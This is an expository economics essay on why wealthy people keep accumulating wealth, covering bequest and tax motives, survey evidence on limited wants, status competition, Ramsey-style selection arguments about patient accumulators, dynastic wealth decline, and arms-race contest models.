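Medical costs are a serious reason for most retired people to save. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, built a model of saving from data on 4,634 retired American households. They calculated that average wealth would fall by 3.1% if people had no medical costs to pay, by 14.8% if they did not want to leave bequests, and by 42.5% if both reasons disappeared. The combined effect is larger than the two separate effects added together because the same savings can serve both purposes, so people who lose one reason to save still have the other.

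Richer households in this study saved more for bequests than for medical costs. For a billionaire, even $10 million of care would use at most 1% of her fortune. Yet wealth did not grow at significantly different rates for people with and without children, so the apparent bequest motive may partly be a wish to keep one's money until death. Carroll's equations describe both motives equally well.

Owning a successful business better explains how large fortunes grow. In the earlier saving example, raising the return from 5% to 15% raises the saving rate from 40% to 80% of income. A founder with a very profitable company can therefore save most of her income without any special love of wealth. But she would still spend 3% of her wealth each year, so high returns are a better explanation for the growth of billionaires' fortunes than for their low spending.

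An owner may also keep her shares to put off tax, and in the United States the gain usually escapes income tax if she keeps them until she dies. But she can borrow against them to pay for spending, and she generally owes no tax on the gain if she gives them to charity. Kaplow also points out that rich Americans could reduce estate taxes by giving more to their children while alive, and that gifts to charity during life earn an income tax deduction that bequests do not. Many rich people wait anyway. In his model, a stronger taste for wealth produces this pattern because it reduces both spending and gifts in every year of life.

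Some rich people who keep saving may be planning to give the money away later. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died, and many foundations and universities owe their endowments to people who first spent decades getting rich. A donor who earns 7% a year can nearly double her gift by waiting ten years. Until she gives, her saving looks the same as that of someone who only wants to be rich.

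*A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) explains high saving by the rich through attitudes to risk that change over time, without assuming that people value wealth itself. The riskier investments of the wealthy don't show which explanation is right, because Carroll's preferences also predict them. Francis shows that a person with Carroll's preferences becomes less averse to risk as she gets richer.

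### Telling the motives apart

Some of the best evidence comes from people who learned that they were dying. In *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007), Kopczuk studied American estate tax returns filed in 1977, which recorded the length of each person's last illness. The data included 29,407 estates worth more than $120,000, roughly the richest 6% of adults who died, and he concentrated on married men. Compared with the reported estates of men who died instantly, those of men who had been ill for months or years were 15–20% smaller, and those of men who had been ill for days or weeks were about 5–10% smaller.

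Kopczuk found signs that the difference came from tax planning, including more transfers arranged in advance to take effect only at death. The difference was also much smaller among men who died after a tax cut in January 1977, when there was less to gain from planning. Medical bills and funeral costs together came to at most 4% of estates of this size, too little to explain the difference.

Kopczuk concluded that these men cared about who got their money but cared more about keeping it while they lived. If they had cared only about their heirs, they would have planned earlier, when avoiding tax was easier, but they would have had no reason to plan even when dying if they had cared only about owning wealth. He also allowed that people may put off planning because they don't like to think about death.

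The economist Eduard Suari-Andreu used the same approach on Dutch data. A terminal illness of more than ten years reduced financial wealth at death only among married men, especially the wealthiest. He took this as evidence of a bequest motive. Like Kopczuk's result, it shows that rich people care where their money goes, but not that they saved it in order to leave it to someone.

Researchers could learn more by following founders who sell their companies for cash. Once a founder has paid the tax on the sale, she no longer needs to keep money in the business or put off a tax bill. If she then spends or gives away much more, those reasons probably explained her earlier saving. If she keeps reinvesting nearly everything, she probably has another motive.

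Gifts to foundations could help researchers distinguish saving for planned philanthropy from saving out of a taste for wealth itself. A donor who wants only to help others should be willing to move her money early into an independent foundation that can invest it as well as she can. If she delays, or gives only to a foundation she controls, she may also value owning the money or the power that comes with it. Kaplow notes that donors to trusts and private foundations can retain some sense that the money is still theirs. Researchers would therefore need to record who decides how the money is used as well as how much each donor has given.

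## Do people want more without limit?

Economics textbooks usually assume that human wants are unlimited. If that is true of everyone, growth will never end the competition for resources. But if most people would stop wanting more at some point, the pressure for endless accumulation has to come from a minority or from rivalry. Psychologists have tested the assumption by asking people how much they want and by watching when they stop working for more.

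### How much money people say they need

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money it would take. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top amount would have made someone the richest person in the world at the time, according to Bain in CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Fewer than a quarter of all participants chose $100 billion.

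Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* found that the share of people who wanted as much money as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people think of themselves as part of a group and accept large differences in power, except in China, where few people had unlimited wants. A country's level of economic development made no difference, so there is no sign that people gain or lose the wish for unlimited money as their country grows richer.

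Very few people have had $10 million, so most participants were guessing what it would be like. The question was also about a person's own ideal life, so someone might answer "$10 million" and still want far more money to influence an election or protect her company from a competitor.

Limited wants can also be very large. At a 5% return, $10 million pays $500,000 a year. The world economy would have to be more than thirty times its current size for everyone alive to have that income. Growth on that scale would satisfy most of the people in this survey, but not those who chose $100 billion.

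In a large American study that ran from 1975 to 1991, about a third of people reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer such wants on average. Bain and Bongiorno (2024) report this in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, using the full data on 11,865 people. Some economists had objected that they overlooked evidence from this study, which Richard Easterlin and others had used to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. Bain and Bongiorno say those earlier papers used highly selective parts of the data.

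### Earning more than one can use

People may also keep accumulating without wanting more. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, and three colleagues studied this in *Overearning* (2013). As Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes, participants listened to pleasant piano music and could earn chocolates by repeatedly pressing a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. "High earners" needed 20 presses per chocolate and "low earners" 120. Participants could eat their chocolates afterwards, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any away.

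The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. They pressed the button about 214 times, when 86 presses would have earned everything they ate. The low earners earned 2.5 chocolates. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people tend to work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, a tendency they called "mindless accumulation".

In a second experiment, participants earned jokes, which then all appeared on a screen within three minutes. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average, because with more than that the jokes went by too quickly to enjoy. People earned 11.3, but those who were first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

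Earning more than you can use is poor evidence of unlimited wants, since the high earners didn't want 10.7 chocolates. But a single question stopped most of the excess, and billionaires have advisers who ask them about their goals all the time. Pressing a button is also tiring, whereas a fortune can grow without effort from its owner. Hsee presents the link to real working life only as a possibility.

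### Does happiness keep rising with money?

In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found that day-to-day happiness kept rising with income above $75,000 a year, the point where psychologists had widely believed it stopped, based on a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton. Killingsworth used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults on how they felt at particular moments. Happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners, so doubling an income from $200,000 to $400,000 went with about the same gain as doubling it from $50,000 to $100,000.

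Killingsworth and Kahneman then analysed the data together. They found that happiness plateaued only among the unhappiest 20% of people, once their income passed $100,000 (Advisory Board, 2023). Barbara Mellers, who worked with them, concluded that no single relationship connects money and emotional well-being (Fortune, 2025).

Few of these people were rich, so in *Money and Happiness* (2024) Killingsworth compared his American sample with two groups of wealthy people from older studies. People on low incomes rated their life satisfaction at just above 4 out of 7, and the wealthy groups rated theirs at close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. Killingsworth cautions that this doesn't prove money caused the difference.

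One of the two groups was 49 people from the 1983 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. The other was 2,129 millionaires in 17 countries, whom Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) divided into four wealth brackets in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. Among these millionaires, however, satisfaction differed little between brackets. The averages ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97, although everyone in the top bracket ($15 million or more) had at least five times the wealth of anyone in the bottom one ($1.5–2.9 million). In a second sample of 2,026 people with at least $1 million, only those with $10 million or more were happier than the least wealthy, and the difference was small.

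So happiness may stop rising with wealth among the rich, or the scale may be too short to show further increases. Someone who already answers 6 out of 7 has little room to report that her life has improved. Happy people may also find it easier to become rich. In both samples, people who had earned their money were slightly happier than those who had inherited or married into it, so some of the satisfaction may come from success rather than from having money.

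### Do millionaires think they have enough?

The second survey also asked what increase in wealth would make people one point happier on a ten-point scale. Nearly 37% said no increase would. About 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. Most of those who hoped to reach a perfect 10 thought they would need two, five or ten times what they had.

People gave much the same answers at every level of wealth. Someone with $1 million who wants to double it needs another $1 million, while someone with $20 million needs another $20 million. Logarithmic preferences would produce this pattern, because a doubling is worth the same at any level of wealth. The answers also cast some doubt on the guess that $10 million would be enough, since many people who had that much still thought more would make them happier. But people who want a lot of money may be more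 likely to end up with $10 million, so the survey can't show that getting rich made them want more.

Donnelly and colleagues point out that the "no increase" answer is also ambiguous. It could come from someone who is happy with her wealth, or from someone who thinks only an unrealistically large increase would make a difference.

None of this research includes many of the very rich, who matter most here. Only about 250 people in the first millionaire sample had $15 million or more, and about 200 in the second had $10 million or more. A billionaire would have ticked the same box as someone with $16 million. More than a third of the first sample also reported a personal income below $50,000, which suggests that many owned assets that paid them little, or that some gave wrong figures. Ordinary surveys include even fewer rich people. Donnelly and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies of income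 and well-being in which only one sample included anyone earning more than $150,000.

The evidence suggests that most people have limited wants for their own lives, though a sizeable minority say they do not. Nobody has measured how common unlimited wants are among billionaires, but people who value power and success are probably more likely than others to try to become billionaires. Even a small minority with unlimited wants could matter a great deal if it ended up with most of the wealth.

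### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Keynes thought people would use growing productivity to work less. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted a working week of about fifteen hours by 2030, and thought people would want even that much work mainly to stay contented. American output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, according to Chicago Booth Review, but the average working year shrank only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. Americans took nearly all of the gain as more goods and services, although they could have produced as much as they did in 1950 by working less than ten hours a week.

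Keynes's forecast looks better when measured over a lifetime. In *The 15-Hour Week*, Crafts (2022) calculates that the hours people in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and work at home over their lifetimes rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, mostly because people live longer and retire for longer. Crafts thinks this is rather more than Keynes would have expected. The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse estimates that a 20-year-old student today will work an average of about 20 hours a week over her life, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930.

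Working hours are an imperfect guide to how much people want, because employers often set them and people need to save for long retirements. *Keeping Up by Working More* (Obst, 2025) cites figures showing that in Germany, women with full-time jobs would like to work 6.2 fewer hours a week and men 5.5 fewer. Typical incomes are also still far below the $500,000 a year that $10 million would pay, so people who keep working long hours may have limited wants that they are nowhere near satisfying.

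### Status races

Keynes did not expect abundance to satisfy people's relative needs, which they can meet only by rising above others. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" for things whose value depends on having more or better than others, such as a high rank or the best site on a bay. The economist Robert Frank later argued that people spend too much on such goods because each person's spending makes everyone else's look smaller.

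Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara give parties that cost $100,000, $150,000 and $250,000, and each cares only about how their party ranks against the others. Ana doubles her spending to $200,000 and overtakes Ben. Ben then doubles his to $300,000 and overtakes Cara, who responds by doubling hers to $500,000. The ranking is the same as before, but together they now spend $1 million instead of $500,000. All three would have been better off agreeing not to start, but each had a reason to spend more and still does. The race ends only when another round would cost someone more than a higher rank is worth to them, which could take a long time for people with little else to spend money on.

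Sara Solnick and David Hemenway developed a way to measure how much people care about rank by asking them to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, they have more than other people, and in the other, they have more than in the first world but less than everyone else. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias quotes two such questions. In the first, 33% of people preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. In the second, all the sums were four times as large, and 48% chose the higher rank. Rank seems to matter more to people once they have plenty of money, as Keynes would have expected.

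People care about rank in some things much more than in others. The economist Robin Hanson had complained that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence on this, but in *Mea Culpa*, on Overcoming Bias, he lists four studies that do. Solnick and Hemenway found that people cared most about being more attractive and intelligent than others, and little about having longer holidays. Health and safety were among the things where rank mattered least. A Swedish study found that people cared a lot about having a better car than others, but not a safer one.

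Obst tested whether comparison also makes people work more. He asked university students to imagine a future relative who earned €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week, and to choose between a €4,000 raise and five fewer hours of work for that relative. In one version, half of the relative's peers took the raise and half took the time off, so the relative would earn either €2,000 more or €2,000 less than the peers' average. In the other version, the students chose for the relative and all the peers together, so nobody could get ahead or fall behind. A larger share of students chose the raise in the first version (47%) than in the second (36%).

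Comparison therefore changed the choices of roughly one student in ten, and most students didn't choose the money in either version. The choices were hypothetical, and Obst acknowledges that some students may have thought longer hours would help the relative win a promotion. Comparison had some of its strongest effects when the extra income would pay for clothes, food, education, health care or a private pension. So although people don't usually care about being healthier than others, they may work longer when they see their peers spending more on health.

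### Bidding and building

Accounts of status competition often miss the difference between bidding for something that already exists and building something new. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all want the only beach on a bay. Bidding starts at $10 million, and Cara wins at $100 million. The bidding war has moved an extra $90 million from Cara to the seller, but the beach is no larger and the higher price has used up no steel, energy or labour. If all three bidders become ten times as rich, the price may rise tenfold, but the increase is still only a transfer of money.

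If they compete to own the biggest yacht instead, each new yacht takes more steel, fuel and labour than the last, leaving less for hospitals and houses. Competition for the beach can make people want unlimited wealth, but only a race to build creates unlimited demand for resources. Competition for the beach can still lead to more building if Ben builds factories to earn enough to outbid Cara next time. But if he just moves money out of other investments, other people lose only the chance to own the beach.

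In a 2026 post in his newsletter *The Real AI*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that "post-scarcity" is a misleading promise because physical space, health and longevity, status, security and energy will never be abundant. In his view, rich people still work hard because they compete for money, power and status, and because work gives their lives meaning, which is a reason that doesn't involve wanting more money.

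Several readers disagreed with his list. One argued that health doesn't belong on it with space and energy, because once technology can keep a person healthy, she needs only a steady amount of upkeep. Another argued that health, longevity and security would be scarce only to the extent that they require space and energy. They are probably right about health, because one person can use only so much medical care and people care little about being healthier than their neighbours. Security against accidents and disease is similar, but how much security a person needs against an armed rival depends on how strong the rival becomes.

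Space is limited, but people don't necessarily want ever more of it, and they compete for the best places mostly by bidding. Races to build, by contrast, use up energy. Status is scarce by definition if everyone competes in the same ranking. But another reader pointed out that most people used to find their place among family, friends and neighbours. A choir, a chess club and a village can each have its own most admired member, who doesn't need to keep getting richer to be admired.

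### What the rich may want next

When people have enough of one thing, they usually want something else. About 40% of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. People can eat only so much, so as farms became more productive, families spent a smaller share of their income on food and more on other things. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas expects AI to reduce the share spent on most manufactured goods in the same way. He predicts people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, therapy, live performance, handmade goods and other things people value partly because a human provides them.

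Imas thinks such wants are hard to satisfy because they involve comparison. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that randomly chosen others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. In another study, with Graelin Mandel, people valued a human-made art print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated one only 21% more.

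Other research suggests that having an audience matters a great deal. In a survey described by UCLA Anderson Review, people valued being seen to do better than their peers about five times as much as quietly knowing that they had. Both motives may exist, but paying double for a product that others can't get is very different from wanting a second billion dollars. Imas himself doesn't think demand is limitless, because people have only so much time to enjoy what they buy.

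In reply to the essay, Trammell argued that inventors keep creating new things to want. Rich people have probably spent more than poor people on human services since the Dark Ages, and societies are now hundreds of times richer. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, presumably because people have found so many new machine-made things to buy. So what billionaires buy today may be a poor guide to what people will want when everyone is that rich.

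If Imas is right, much of the future competition among the rich will resemble bidding for beachfront property. There are only so many human teachers and performers, and paying them more doesn't require more steel or energy. If Trammell is right, the rich may keep finding new uses for resources, such as private space stations and then bigger ones, which would take far more steel and energy than hiring a private singer.

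## Can a few people who never have enough end up owning most things?

Suppose that people who always want more own 1% of all wealth. They reinvest nearly everything they earn, and their wealth grows by 9% a year. Everyone else spends more, and their wealth grows by 5% a year. The first group's wealth then grows about 3.8% a year relative to everyone else's (1.09/1.05), so it reaches half of the total after about 123 years (ln(99)/ln(1.09/1.05)).

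Higher returns make this happen much sooner. If investments return 30% a year, and accumulators reinvest 95% of that while everyone else reinvests 50%, the accumulators' wealth grows by 28.5% a year and everyone else's by 15%. The accumulators then own half of everything after about 41 years.

| Years | Accumulators' share (9% against 5%) | Accumulators' share (28.5% against 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
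| 20 | 2% | 9% |
| 50 | 6% | 72% |
| 100 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 95% | nearly 100% |

The selection argument is that people who keep saving eventually own more than people who stop, however few they are at the start. This matters because an economy produces what people with money want to buy or build. If accumulators own 95% of everything and want rockets, most factories will end up making rocket parts, even if nearly everyone else already has enough.

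The arithmetic doesn't depend on why people accumulate wealth. An owner who has all she wants and forgets about her shares keeps up with the greediest investor in the same company. The argument depends on a lasting gap in growth rates, and four percentage points is a large gap. The American survey data described earlier suggest that wealth grows at similar or only moderately different rates across most of the distribution, but surveys could easily miss a few unusual people at the very top.

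### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Frank Ramsey reached a similar conclusion in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he imagined families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves and can spend more each year, while one whose discount rate is above it lives beyond its means and has to spend less and less.

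Ramsey also assumed that some finite income gives a family the greatest possible happiness, which he called "bliss", and that nobody can survive below some minimum. The economy can therefore reach equilibrium only when every patient family has reached bliss and every impatient one has fallen to the minimum. He described the result as "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The rich families in his model got rich because they were willing to wait, and they have stopped wanting more.

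Becker (1980) proved the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model* by assuming that nobody can borrow. Suppose three households discount the future by 2%, 3% and 4% a year, and capital returns 6% after wear and tear. All three save. But the number of workers is fixed, so each new machine adds less output than the last and the return falls. Once it drops below 4%, the least patient household starts to spend its capital, and below 3% the middle one does too. The economy can stop changing only when the return is 2%. By then the most patient household owns all the capital and the other two live on their wages.

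*On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) sets out the assumptions, which are strict. A fixed number of households live forever, correctly foresee all future wages and returns, and trade in competitive markets. One household is more patient than all the others. Nobody has children, pays tax or makes a bad investment.

Becker showed that the economy can stand still only when the most patient household owns all the capital, but that doesn't mean it will reach that state. Later economists found counterexamples in versions of the model where time moves in steps. In one, the most patient household repeatedly ends up owning nothing. Mitra and Sorger proved that in continuous time, which Ramsey had used, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite period and never loses it again.

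In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin found that less patient people may also own capital in the long run if new people keep arriving without any wealth. The outcome also depends on whether returns fall. The economist Takashi Hayashi notes that if the interest rate stays constant, patient households' wealth grows without limit while that of impatient ones shrinks to nothing or to subsistence. That case becomes more relevant if machines can replace workers and so keep returns from falling.

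### Would a few exceptions be enough?

In June 2026, Patel put the selection argument to Trammell and Imas on his podcast. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to have it build more data centres. Patel thought a couple of people like that would be enough to determine what the whole economy produces, because their part of it would grow faster than the rest.

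Imas replied that the titans of the past built libraries, and that they all died. In his view, people usually accumulate wealth to be admired by their peers and community, and then they spend it. He also expected the rich to consume more if capital became so plentiful that returns fell. He granted that Patel would be right about someone who valued accumulation for its own sake, but said "that's just not how preferences usually work". He said he had nothing to add on whether a few such exceptions could be enough to end up owning most things.

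Trammell answered that such people have always existed. He said they haven't taken over because of what economists call dissipation shocks, in which their children squander the money or their foundations spend it. He listed several motives that have no natural limit. Some people would like to live forever, explore the universe or fill it with monuments to themselves. Others want political, philosophical or religious influence, and try to outspend each other to shape what society believes. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might want to create new happy beings. Trammell traced this idea to Nick Bostrom, who suggested that a future civilisation could use the energy of the stars to run simulations of happy minds.

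Utilitarians come closest to having linear preferences, because they value the billionth happy being as much as the first. The desire for influence is limitless only while opponents keep spending, because someone who has already persuaded everyone has no more influence to buy.

Imas is probably right about most rich people, but the selection argument is about the unusual ones. His point about death is harder to answer. Natural selection works because offspring inherit their parents' traits, but an accumulator's heirs may not share her desire for more wealth. In the 45 years between a founder getting rich at 40 and dying at 85, the accumulators in the 9% example go from 1% of all wealth to only about 5%, so they would need successors who keep accumulating to end up with most of it. In the 28.5% example, they reach 60% in the same 45 years and don't need successors.

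### Patience, risk and obedient heirs

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, argues that if nearly all income came from capital, most wealth would end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on in the same way.

Their "right amount of risk" is close to what investors would take under the Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by John Kelly. Under this rule, investors choose the bets that maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and you can bet on heads at even odds. You would then bet 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of your money on every flip. If you start with $25 and 60 of the next 100 flips are heads, you end up with $25 × 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about $187. If you bet half your money each time, the same flips leave you with 84 cents.

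Betting everything gives the highest average winnings, but you lose it all on the first tails. If a thousand people did it, about six would still have money after ten flips, each with 1,024 times what they started with. After twenty flips, probably nobody would have any money left.

This counts against the idea that the greediest will end up owning everything. Someone with linear preferences for money cares only about her average winnings, so she would bet it all. The Kelly rule suits someone with logarithmic preferences. Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, Kelly-like investors will almost certainly end up with nearly everything, given enough time. In the meantime, the richest people may well be gamblers who have been lucky so far. Trammell and Patel advise people who are not yet among the richest to take unusually large risks.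 Most of those people would go bust, but Trammell and Patel see no other way for them to catch up.

Few people seem to follow the rule naturally. In 2013 the investor Victor Haghani and his colleague Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each to bet on a 60% coin for half an hour, with winnings capped at $250. Advisor Perspectives' *The Puzzle of the Missing Billionaires* (2023), an excerpt from a book by Haghani and James White, reports that more than 90% should have reached the cap with sensible bets, but only 20% did, and over a quarter lost everything.

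Even a patient investor who takes the right risks has to pass the money on. Until a century or two ago, many Western countries allowed the fee tail, a form of inheritance that stopped heirs from selling the family's land. Family trusts can now similarly limit how quickly descendants spend their inheritance. Foundations usually have less freedom to accumulate wealth, because American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that earns 5% therefore can't grow from its returns, though Trammell and Patel say there are ways around the rule.

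### The missing billionaires

If some families' fortunes had kept growing faster than everyone else's since 1900, those families should be easy to find by now. The US census of 1900 recorded about 4,000 millionaires. In *The Missing Billionaires*, Haghani and White (2023) calculate that a family that had $5 million then, kept it in American shares, spent or gave away 2% a year and had a typical number of children would have produced about 16 billionaire households. If a quarter of the millionaires started with that much, they should have nearly 16,000 billionaire descendants. In 2022 *Forbes* counted just over 700 billionaires in the country, and Haghani and White say it is hard to find even one whose fortune goes back to a millionaire of 1900.

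Small differences in spending could explain much of the shortfall. American shares returned about 10% a year over this period. If we ignore tax, a family that spent 2% of its wealth each year would now have nearly ten times as much as one that spent 4%. The calculation also relies on hindsight, since few people in 1900 could have known how well American shares would do, or bought a little of every company.

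Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, followed the 400 richest Americans on the first *Forbes* list, from 1982. By 2014 only 34 of them were still on the list, and 69 of the 297 original families still had a member on it. The original families' fortunes had grown about sixfold on average, while a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold. The comparison assumes the portfolio's owner paid no tax and spent nothing, so the gap mostly measures what the families spent, gave away, lost and paid in tax.

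A family can also drop off the list without losing its fortune. A family with $100 million in 1982 whose wealth grew sixfold would have had about $600 million in 2014, but it would have missed the list because the minimum had risen from $75 million to about $1.5 billion. The minimum reached $4.4 billion in 2026, according to InnovationMap (2026). Zheng (2021) points out that the usual sources don't record what happens to people after they leave the list, and built a dataset that keeps following them.

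New fortunes displace old ones quickly. Arnott and colleagues found that, on average, the families on any year's Forbes 400 list held less than half of the list's wealth 23 years later. The 2025 list had 14 newcomers, and the richest of them, Edwin Chen, had $18 billion from Surge AI, a data-labelling company he founded in 2020 (GOBankingRates, *14 Billionaires Who Are New to the Forbes 400 List in 2025*, 2025). The richest people in the world in 2026 were mostly founders of technology companies (Scripps News, 2026).

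In *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, Gomez (2023) used the *Forbes* lists to separate the growth of fortunes already at the top from the effect of people overtaking them. He found that this turnover accounted for half of the recent rise in wealth inequality at the top. The selection argument doesn't explain that half, because it predicts a growing share for people who are already rich and keep saving.

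Turnover may be slowing, however. In *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, Fernholz and Hagler (2024) compared family rankings five years apart. The correlation between them, which would be 1 if no family had changed places, rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families also entered the top 50 and top 100. Fernholz and Hagler warn that *Forbes* may simply have become better at tracking the same people, and that more people on the earlier lists may have died. Their data end in 2020, before the recent boom in AI fortunes.

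### What breaks up a fortune

Cornelius Vanderbilt was the richest man in the world when he died in 1877, and he left about $100 million to his eldest son. When 120 of his descendants met at Vanderbilt University in 1973, none was a millionaire. In his foreword to Haghani and White's book, Emmanuel Roman, who runs the investment firm PIMCO, writes that he and Haghani concluded the family had put too much money into too few investments and had failed to match its spending to the risks it was taking. Roman had first suspected war, taxes, divorce or the crash of 1929, but none of these explained the loss.

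Having many heirs is a weaker explanation than it seems. If someone with $1 billion leaves equal shares to four children, each gets $250 million and the family disappears from the rich lists, but together the children still own $1 billion. The family's share of total wealth falls only if the heirs spend more or invest worse than other people do. Arnott and colleagues think this usually happens, because founders have rare talents that their children seldom share. Patel also said that heirs tend to manage money worse than founders do, and that some founders leave their money to a trust instead because they care more about the game of accumulating it than about their children having it.

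Taxes take far more from owners than they did in the nineteenth century, when income and capital gains were taxed little or not at all. Today, owners' estates may owe tax as well. Wars can also destroy enormous amounts of capital. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the world's capital was worth about six years' income before the First World War and about two after both world wars and the Depression, though it has since recovered. But destruction changes who owns what only if it hits some owners harder than others, and the great American fortunes faded even though the wars destroyed little property in the United States.

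Until recently it was also very hard to own a share of everything. Patel argued that a small fraction of the companies of a century ago produced most of the wealth that followed, so families who hadn't invested in them fell behind. He guessed that if the Rockefellers' fortune had grown as fast as the economy, they would be trillionaires by now. His guess is a little too high. John D. Rockefeller's $1.35 billion was about 2% of American output in 1918, and the same share today would be roughly $630 billion, divided among hundreds of descendants.

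Most people who get very rich do so by owning a single company, and many fortunes are lost the same way. Atkeson and Irie (2020) found that changes in the value of family firms can explain much of why families move up and down the wealth distribution. Yoshiaki Tsutsumi, a Japanese businessman, topped the 1987 *Forbes* list of the world's richest people with $20 billion, but by 2006 he had $1.2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Piketty’s erroneous data*. Index funds now let anyone buy a small piece of every listed company. But private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, by Trammell and Patel's figures, and billionaires can invest in these companies far more easily than other people.

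Arnott and colleagues estimate that the richest American families of 1918 lost about 4% a year relative to average income over the following century. Some decline was to be expected, because families picked at the height of their success tend to fall back. But suppose that death, careless heirs, taxes and bad investments together reduce accumulators' annual growth by four percentage points more than everyone else's. If everyone else's wealth grows by 5% a year, accumulators whose wealth would otherwise grow by 9% would only keep pace, and their share of wealth would stay at 1%. Accumulators whose wealth would otherwise grow by 28.5% would still overtake the rest, but after 58 years instead of 41.

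## Why can defence against rivals create demand with no ceiling?

People who already have enough may still try to get more if they fear losing what they have. Thomas Hobbes made this argument in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought everyone has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. Some people hope for greater pleasures, he wrote, but others would be content with moderate power and seek more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they need to live well. His example was kings, who have the most power and still try to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

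Hobbes thought there were other motives besides fear. Once a king feels secure, he wants something else, such as fame from new conquests, comfort or flattery. Of these, only conquest requires a bigger army. Hobbes also thought that fear of death and love of comfort make people willing to obey a common ruler who protects them, so fear can end a struggle for power as well as start one.

### The security dilemma

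The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, is a modern version of this problem. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how it can trap even states whose goals are compatible. Suppose two neighbouring countries want only to keep their own territory. One buys 100 tanks to guard the border. The other can't be sure what the tanks are for, so it buys 150. The first country is now less safe than before it bought any, so it orders more. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes this as a spiral in which states that seek only security end up competing.

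Rivals may arm even when they understand each other's aims perfectly. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Suppose each produces 100 units a year, spends 40 on arms and lives on the other 60. A state that conquered its rival would no longer need to spend the 40. This creates what Fearon calls a feedback loop, in which the more a state spends on deterrence, the less peace is worth to it, and the more its rival must spend to deter it from attacking.

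### When rivals can take everything

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out how much two rivals would spend on such a struggle. Each side in his model has resources *R*. It puts an amount *F* into fighting and uses the rest to produce goods. The two sides then divide everything they have both produced according to their relative strength, and the first side's share is

*F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*).

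The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. If one side puts in twice as much as the other, its share of the output is 2^*m* times the other's. A side's share can also be read as its chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything, as long as both sides care only about their average winnings.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, derive the result by comparing what a side gains and loses from one more unit of fighting. When both sides put in *F*, an extra unit raises a side's share by *m*/(4*F*). Total output is 2(*R* − *F*), so the larger share is worth *m*(*R* − *F*)/(2*F*). But the extra unit also reduces output by one, and the side would have received half of that. Neither side wants to change its spending when the gain equals the loss:

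*m*(*R* − *F*)/(2*F*) = 1/2, which gives *F* = *mR*/(1 + *m*).

With *m* = 1, each side puts half its resources into fighting. If each has 100 units, it spends 50 and has 50 left to consume, and if each has 1,000, it spends 500. Both would be better off if neither fought, but restraint is hard to sustain. For example, if both spent only 20 of their 100 units, each would receive 80. A side that then raised its spending to 30 would receive 90, while the other's income would fall to 60.

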